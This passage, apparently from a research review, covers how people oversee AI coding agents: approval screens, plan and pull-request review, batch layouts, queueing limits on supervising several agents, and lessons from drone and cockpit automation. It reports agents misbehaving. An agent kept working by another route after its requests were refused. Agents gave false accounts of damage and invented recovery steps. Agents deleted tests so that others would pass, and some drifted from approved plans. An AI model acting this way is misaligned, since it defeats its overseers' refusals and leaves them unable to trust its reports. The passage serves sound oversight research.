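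The advantage of the consequence view over the log is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the consequence view and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more. Chance could also explain the difference in approvals of legitimate requests. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the consequence view, though the interval only just excluded zero. The two interfaces were about equally demanding.

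When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface. A summary ought to be most useful in these cases, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short and that a diagram of how one file led to another might work better.

The experiment's catch rates are probably higher than those in ordinary work, since half the requests were harmful and people had nothing else to do. The consequence view also took about 17 seconds longer to read than the short description. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, that adds about 15 hours of reading for each additional harmful request caught, even at the experiment's catch rates. If automated review has already removed most harmless requests and one in six of the rest is harmful, it adds five or six minutes. A full account of the consequences is therefore best kept for the few requests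 that reach a person after filtering.

A consequence statement is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In a separate test on 120 harmful actions, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program flagged 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It detected 69 of 80 harmful combinations of steps when it had a complete record of the agent's actions, but only 51 when part of the record was missing.

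Nobody has tested how people respond to a confident summary that is wrong, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives some reason to worry. Its 12 participants found agents' errors faster with a redesigned display of the agent's steps, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Each statement in a summary should therefore link to the recorded steps that support it, and the screen should show clearly when part of the record is missing.

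### A plan

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Many of the refused plans may just have needed changes. A programmer may want the agent to use another library, start with a smaller change or leave the documentation alone, none of which involves danger. If 5 plans in 100 were dangerous, and users refused two of those and 37 harmless ones, they would refuse 39% of plans but still approve three of the five dangerous ones.

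An experiment with no dangerous plans produced a similar figure. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people use a spreadsheet agent for tasks such as drawing up a household budget or choosing a film. Each person did one task with a plan mode and one without. Ten of the 24 (42%) changed the first plan they saw. They were expressing preferences, as when someone with no debts removes the debt category from a budget.

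People told the agent more about what they wanted by answering its questions before it proposed a plan than they did after seeing the plan. They answered 88 of 99 questions, and their answers supplied 37% of the new requirements they expressed in plan mode, compared with 7% after they saw the plan. The finished spreadsheets were much the same with and without planning. People who planned made fewer corrections afterwards, but took 10.4 minutes per task instead of 8.8.

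When an instruction is unclear, asking a question may work better than showing a plan. Kumar and colleagues told their agent to keep plans to seven one-sentence steps without technical detail, which makes them easy to read. But a plan like that for the branch clean-up would just repeat the user's ambiguous words, "delete old branches". Asking the user which branches they meant would resolve the ambiguity.

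*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice when a plan is wrong, using 248 participants and a simulated assistant that handled everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some people could edit the plan before the assistant began, some could check and correct each action as it came up, some could do both and some neither.

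Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. Those who could edit the plans often made them worse. The three correct plans started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Editing clearly helped with only one flawed plan, which put two currency exchanges in a single step, so the assistant skipped one. Nobody got the right result from the unedited plan, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

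Approving a plan can't prevent mistakes the assistant makes later, when carrying it out. In another task, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of people who left both planning and execution to the assistant got the right result, compared with 23% of those who checked its actions.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the error rates are out of date. People's willingness to trust a plausible plan is more likely to have lasted.

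Making people think harder about a plan has not clearly helped either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before the final judgement, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group accepted fewer flawed drafts than the what-if group, but neither differed reliably from the control group. In one adjusted analysis, the assumptions group judged the drafts less accurately than the control group. There is not yet a good case for adding such exercises to an approval screen.

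A sound plan helps only if the agent keeps to it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models and eight variations of the plan. Agents sometimes departed from the plan, but did so less when they were periodically reminded of it. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the actions it describes, and the system should request approval again when the agent departs from the plan in a way that matters. Deletions, payments and messages to other people need their own approval unless the plan spelled them out.

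### Finished work

A person who reviews finished work sees what the agent did rather than a prediction of what it will do. Programmers already do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone normally reviews before they are merged into the main version. Research on pull requests is the best evidence on how much finished work a person can usefully review at once.

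In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that a reviewer commented on any given file by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file with a 30% chance of a comment in a five-file change would have about a 15% chance in a 15-file change.

Comments are a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a file closely and have nothing to say. Rahman and colleagues therefore also checked which files later needed bug fixes. Files needed fixes least often when they were in pull requests of around ten files, and more often in both very small and very large ones. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. This is a reason not to split related work into tiny pieces, though very small pull requests may also have a higher rate because projects use them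 for code that already had problems.

The order in which files are shown also matters. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and 56.7% of files in first position later needed a fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. That difference is small and could reflect what kinds of file come late in the alphabet. An experiment with 106 people by Fregnan and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. Reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, and they spent less time on later files.

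Agents can easily produce work faster than anyone can read it properly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats the common advice to review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. At that rate, a 2,000-line change would take at least ten hours to review.

Many agent-written changes get no visible human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which covers popular projects, agents alone reviewed 59% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review. People alone reviewed 10%, and people and agents together the other 31%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. The data are from 2025, and habits may have changed since.

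When people do take part, they seem to check the work rather than approve it automatically. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did, though projects merged the agents' work faster. The extra discussion could be due to closer attention or to worse code.

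Rejections of finished work are as hard to interpret as rejections of plans. *Who Finishes the Job?* also cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. At that rate, a team that counted every rejection as a problem caught would overstate its reviewers' success nearly threefold.

Records of whole coding sessions are more worrying. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote overall, and 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Yet the code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether users kept more because the code suited them better or because they looked less closely. The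 flaws make careless review plausible but don't prove it, because a scanning program found them and a careful reader might have missed them.

Many practitioners believe agents' code is hard to review because it looks tidy. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) combines such views into a theory that polished code makes reviewers less careful and a heavy workload makes them skim. The paper doesn't test whether these opinions are correct.

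Reviewing only finished work has a more serious limit, because some damage, such as a leaked password, cannot be undone by then. Among the file-damage reports with a clear outcome, 40% involved permanent losses and another 29% took considerable effort to repair.

A system can avoid part of this problem by letting the agent finish its work before any changes take effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that does this. The agent works as though its changes were real, but YoloFS keeps them separate from the user's actual files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent still needs the user's permission before opening sensitive files.

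In tests with 11 tasks that caused hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. A person might still miss those three bad changes in a long list, since a large final review has the same problems as a large pull request.

YoloFS protects only files, but designers can apply the idea more widely. An agent can leave emails as drafts and prepare payments without sending them. The person then reviews finished work before it affects anyone, which seems best for tasks that can wait.

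### Laying out a batch

No published experiment seems to have compared layouts for a batch of approval requests, so designers have to rely on evidence from similar tasks.

| Consequence | Requests, each with its own answer | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a contractor the customer contracts | Share the "Partner" folder; move 12 contracts into it | Access yes, but not copies the contractor has downloaded |
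| Removes code from the shared server | Delete branch A; delete branch B | Yes, while somebody still has a copy |
| Changes this project only | Install a package; rename a folder | Yes, by restoring the saved version |

Grouping by consequence puts the folder and the contracts together, whereas a list ordered by time or grouped by type of command might separate them. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports this grouping only indirectly, because it presented one request at a time. Developers want something similar for code. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, and 66% asked for related files to appear together or for control over the order. This shows what developers prefer, but not whether it helps them catch more errors. The finding that reviewers look most closely at the first file is another reason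 to put the highest-stakes groups first.

People should be able to refuse one item without refusing the whole group. If they must accept or reject 15 requests together, stopping one harmful request means wrongly refusing the other 14, and many people will approve them all. This argument rests on arithmetic, and no experiment has tested it on approvals. The screen also needs to show which requests depend on one another, since a later test may not run without a package the person refused to install.

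What a refusal covers also matters. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the refusal of a single action from the refusal of a whole approach. For the contracts, one button could mean "not in this folder" and another "don't give the contractor these documents by any means". The second would apply for the rest of the task. Nobody has measured whether people would choose correctly between the two.

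A fifth of the surveyed practitioners say they approve by default, and a single "approve all" button would make that easier. Leaving the button out adds only a few seconds to a batch of 15, but it may achieve little if people just click "allow" 15 times. A reasonable compromise is to allow one click for a group of changes that are easy to undo and affect only the user's project, and to require separate answers for everything else. A team can test this by planting harmful requests and comparing how many of them people refuse with and without the group button.

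Practitioners already take reversibility into account. In the same survey, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other permissions, and one interviewee relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts say whether and how an action can be reversed, but did not test such labels. A useful label would give the method and any deadline, such as "restorable from last night's backup until Friday". The system should check this itself instead of relying on what the agent reports. In 11% of the file-damage reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent gave a false account of what had happened, and in one of them it made up the recovery steps.

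## How many agents one person can oversee

A clearer screen shortens each decision, so a team may want to give each person more agents. Robotics researchers faced the same choice about twenty years ago, when robots became able to work alone for a while and their operators had time to spare.

### The estimate from robot supervision

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, it takes up two minutes in every twelve, or a sixth of the person's time. Six such robots would take up all of it. The same calculation works for AI agents:

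agents per person = (time an agent can work alone ÷ time each contact takes) + 1.

In the example, the person can attend to five other agents while one works alone, so they can oversee six in total. An agent's time alone ends when it stops to ask something, finishes, or starts producing work below an acceptable standard.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, add that in a mixed team, each robot must be able to work alone for at least as long as the person needs to deal with all the others. Someone overseeing three coding agents that each need two minutes of attention could not add a fourth that can work alone for only five minutes, because dealing with the other three takes six.

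The number of agents one person can oversee depends heavily on what a team counts as time spent on each request. If an agent works for 8 minutes between approval requests and the person answers each one in 8 seconds, the formula gives 61 agents. If the person instead spends a minute recalling what the agent was doing and 30 seconds reading, it gives 6.

A robot that can be left alone for longer isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that just slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer.

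### Why the estimate is an upper limit

Six agents would keep the person in the example busy every minute of the day, but only if each agent needed attention just as the previous contact ended. In practice, two agents will sometimes stop at once, and at other times none will need anything, and the person can't save those idle minutes for later.

Contacts also get longer as the number of agents grows. Crandall and colleagues note that an operator who returns to a robot needs time to work out its situation, and the robot's performance may keep falling in the meantime. Olsen and Goodrich expect this to take more effort with more robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. If the extra effort lengthens each contact from two minutes to three, the limit falls from six agents to four.

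The formula also assumes that the agents' tasks are independent, but coding agents' tasks often aren't. One agent may rename a function while another is writing code that calls it. Three agents form three pairs that could conflict, and six form 15. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, people coped fairly well with three drones but found it harder to control more than six, mainly because of interactions between the drones. The system grouped drones into teams to reduce this work. Giving each coding agent a separate part of the project might have a similar effect.

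### How long agents wait

When requests arrive at random, the average wait before the person starts on one is

average wait = average decision time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time the person is busy. If decisions take a minute on average, requests wait one minute when the person is busy 50% of the time, four minutes at 80% and 19 minutes at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% lets the person answer about a fifth more requests, but each one waits almost five times as long. A busy person has little spare time in which to clear a backlog.

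The formula assumes that some decisions take much longer than others. If every decision took exactly one minute, the waits would be half as long. The formula also assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue gets. With only a few agents, the queue partly limits itself, because an agent waiting for an answer sends no more requests.

A standard model of machines that share one repairer allows for this. The table applies it to agents that work alone for an average of ten minutes, then need the overseer's attention for an average of two, with both times varying at random.

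| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 min | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 min | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 min | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 min | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 8.4 min | 4.9 |

With six agents, only four are working at any moment. Adding four more raises that number by less than one and almost triples the wait for approval. The model doesn't account for the extra effort of remembering ten tasks instead of six.

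*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, overseeing four agents would keep a reviewer below that level, and overseeing five would slightly exceed it. The 70% figure comes from work on supervising vehicles, so a team should use it as a starting point and check how its own reviewers perform.

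### Problems nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell also studied why vehicles wait. Twelve people, nine of them with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of computer assistance.

A drone waited when its operator was deciding what to do about it, was dealing with another drone, or had not noticed that it needed attention. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Cummings and Mitchell recorded a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else, so these waits were not simply the result of having too many tasks at once.

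Their version of the formula adds the waiting time to the contact time:

agents per person = (time alone ÷ (contact time + waiting time)) + 1.

If each contact in the earlier example came after a three-minute wait, the limit would fall from six agents to three. In the busier session, accounting for the waits lowered the estimated limit by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of computer assistance. Three people per level are too few to rank the levels reliably, but the reduction was substantial at every level.

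Highlighting busy periods ahead and suggesting schedule changes to avoid them seems to have made matters worse. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and left drones waiting. A dashboard that forecasts reviewers' workload could distract them in the same way.

An approval request comes with a notification, so people should notice it sooner than they noticed a drone circling for no reason. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may not send one. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An estimate based on approval requests alone would therefore leave out much of the supervision.

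### Too little to do

Keeping people well below 70% busy can also make their oversight worse. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reviews research on pilots and concludes that people generally perform best with a moderate workload. They get bored and monitor the automation less well when they have too little to do, and they concentrate on a few obvious signals and miss the rest when they have too much. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after its crew became preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light and didn't notice that the plane was slowly descending.

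Olson also describes "clumsy automation", which reduces work in quiet periods and adds to it in busy ones. Cockpit computers made cruising easier but required more data entry around take-off and landing. AI agents could do the same if they run smoothly all morning and then all need decisions just before a release. Someone who is busy 50% of the time on average could still have a dull morning and an overloaded afternoon, so a team should look at the busiest hour as well as the daily average.

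Adding more agents is a poor way to relieve an overseer's boredom if it also adds routine approvals. Giving the overseer some of the agents' work would keep them occupied without adding approvals, as long as they can pause that work when a request arrives.

### Management by consent

Automation researchers distinguish two ways to divide decisions between people and machines. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the person to agree, as an agent does when it sends an approval request. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the person stops it. Management by exception requires fewer contacts, so, according to the formula, one person can oversee more agents.

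Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested management by consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descent scenarios and responded to air traffic control instructions, which the aircraft's automated systems would then carry out. Each scenario contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or intervene, for a total of 240 descents.

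Some of the conflicts were in the instruction itself. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other conflicts, the instruction was sound, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or carried it out in an unwanted way.

Pilots often missed the conflicts and allowed actions they should have stopped, especially when they were short of time. They did worse when the problem was in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

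Olson's review describes a similar case from ordinary flying. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach. Pilots often fail to notice, because they look at the displays to confirm what they expect and have no reason to check the limits. The programmer in the opening case could likewise overlook the shared server by checking only for the deletions they expected.

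Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), pilots with high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation detected fewer conflicts. Someone supervising agents may likewise check a request less carefully because they trust the colleague who set the task.

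The experiment is a reason to be careful about adding agents, even though each pilot supervised only one aircraft. A person overseeing eight agents has a vaguer idea of what each will do next than a person overseeing two, and a growing queue puts them under time pressure. Vague expectations and time pressure both made pilots miss conflicts. The pilots were trained professionals, so experience with the system is unlikely to be enough protection.

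### Management by exception

People who manage by exception have to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this decision with air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers. They explained the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. The participants then worked together through simulated incidents, such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure.

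Controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, when there was little evidence that the pilots could not cope. If they waited, they had to take over as the situation was getting worse. Software that flagged problems didn't solve this, because its designers had to choose a threshold for alerts, and the alerts typically came too early or too late.

An AI agent's supervisor faces a similar choice about when to step in. Stopping a long change to a program after ten minutes may interrupt a sound approach that looks odd at first, while stopping it after two hours may leave the program half converted. Dekker and Woods recommend judging how well the pilots are handling a problem, not just whether there is one. Failed tests are normal in programming, so the supervisor doesn't need to intervene if the agent is fixing the fault, but should step in if it starts deleting tests so that the rest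 will pass.

Some systems give the person a fixed time in which to veto an action. In the drone experiment, the highest level of assistance armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. That design's estimated limit fell by only 36%. But a veto protects people only if the operator looks at the action in time. In the simple queue described earlier, with one-minute decisions and a person who is busy 80% of the time, about 72% of requests wait more than 30 seconds, so most actions would run before the person reached them. The system could shorten the queue by dropping these actions from it, but nobody would have reviewed them.

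Letting AI agents act unless a person vetoes them can usefully reduce that person's workload, but a lower workload doesn't show that the person would stop a harmful action in time. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified targets with the help of simulated drones. They performed better and reported less stress and workload when the drones either proposed answers for consent or acted unless vetoed than they did with less automation. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent, and some participants disliked only reviewing the drones' choices.

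### What developers report

Most of the evidence on AI agents is self-reported. In a survey by Wu and colleagues from August and September 2026, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said agents had reduced the mental effort that tasks required. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five activities this demanding.

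The two answers are compatible. Someone who spends an hour closely checking an agent's work may find it tiring and still be glad to have avoided a day of programming. But if they spend the rest of the day supervising more agents, every hour will be as demanding as that one.

Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was one of the hardest activities, and 58% of respondents called it very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were also more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying and that other people's productivity had made them doubt themselves. The correlations were moderate, at 0.34 and 0.37. One developer said that reviewing code instead of writing it had changed how fatigue felt over a long week. The correlations don't establish that demanding supervision causes dissatisfaction or self-doubt, since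 a developer who already dislikes the job may find every part of it more tiring.

The sample has other limits. The researchers recruited people mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and included only current users of coding agents, so they missed anyone who had stopped using them because supervision was too tiring. Most respondents used at least three agent products, but may not have run them at the same time.

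Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and Wu and colleagues found no reliable link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. A person who moves from two agents to eight by granting more autonomy may therefore also review the remaining requests less closely.

Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. This resembles a move from approving each action to stepping in only when something seems wrong. Experienced users may have learned which moments need attention, or they may interrupt more because they let agents go further wrong. Counts of interruptions can't distinguish these explanations, and neither interruptions nor use of automatic approval measures how much harm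 users prevented.

### Longer unattended runs

As agents become able to work alone for longer, the formula gives a higher limit on how many one person can oversee. Agents that worked alone for an hour instead of ten minutes would raise the limit from six to 31 if each contact still took two minutes, but an hour's work usually takes longer to check than ten minutes' work.

Suppose each contact takes one minute to recall the task, plus six seconds of checking for every minute the agent worked.

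| Time alone | Time per contact | Agents per person | If every contact took 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 7 minutes | 9.6 | 31 |
| 8 hours | 49 minutes | 10.8 | 241 |

Longer runs reduce only the time spent recalling tasks. Checking still takes a tenth as long as the agent's work, so one person can never oversee more than 11 agents, however long they work alone. To oversee more, the person has to check faster or check less. Automated tests can speed up checking without necessarily weakening it. Skimming also allows more agents, but it reduces protection against errors.

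Code can take much longer to check than to write. If an agent writes 2,000 lines in an hour and a person reviews them at the recommended 200 lines an hour, the formula gives 1.1 agents. A person running five such agents all day cannot read everything they write.

Long runs also make mistakes harder to spot. According to Olson, pilots are less likely to notice an error as the delay between their input and its effect grows, because they gradually forget what they told the system to do. On long flights, a relief crew may have to monitor the results of instructions that somebody else entered. Someone reviewing an overnight run has the same difficulty, especially if a colleague started it. The agent's report should therefore begin with the original instructions and any later changes.

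Olsen and Goodrich add that preparing a robot for a longer run can take more effort than it saves. Their example is a robot that can work alone for long periods but needs its instructions written in formal logic. The equivalent for AI agents is a long specification, and the time spent writing it should count as contact time.

### Measuring the limit

Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to find the limit by experiment. A team can add agents until another one no longer increases the work the person completes, which is realistic but takes many trials. Or it can give the person more agents than they can handle and count, at regular intervals, how many are working effectively. With ten agents in the earlier queueing example, that count would average just under five.

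An agent can be active without being useful. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end, and an AI agent can likewise work for an hour on the wrong task. It is better to count finished work that doesn't need fixing later than to count active agents.

A team testing how many agents one person can oversee should also plant harmful requests in each trial, because reviewers can clear a longer queue by reading less. If reviewers complete more work with six agents than with four but refuse a smaller share of the planted requests, some of the extra output may have come from weaker checks.
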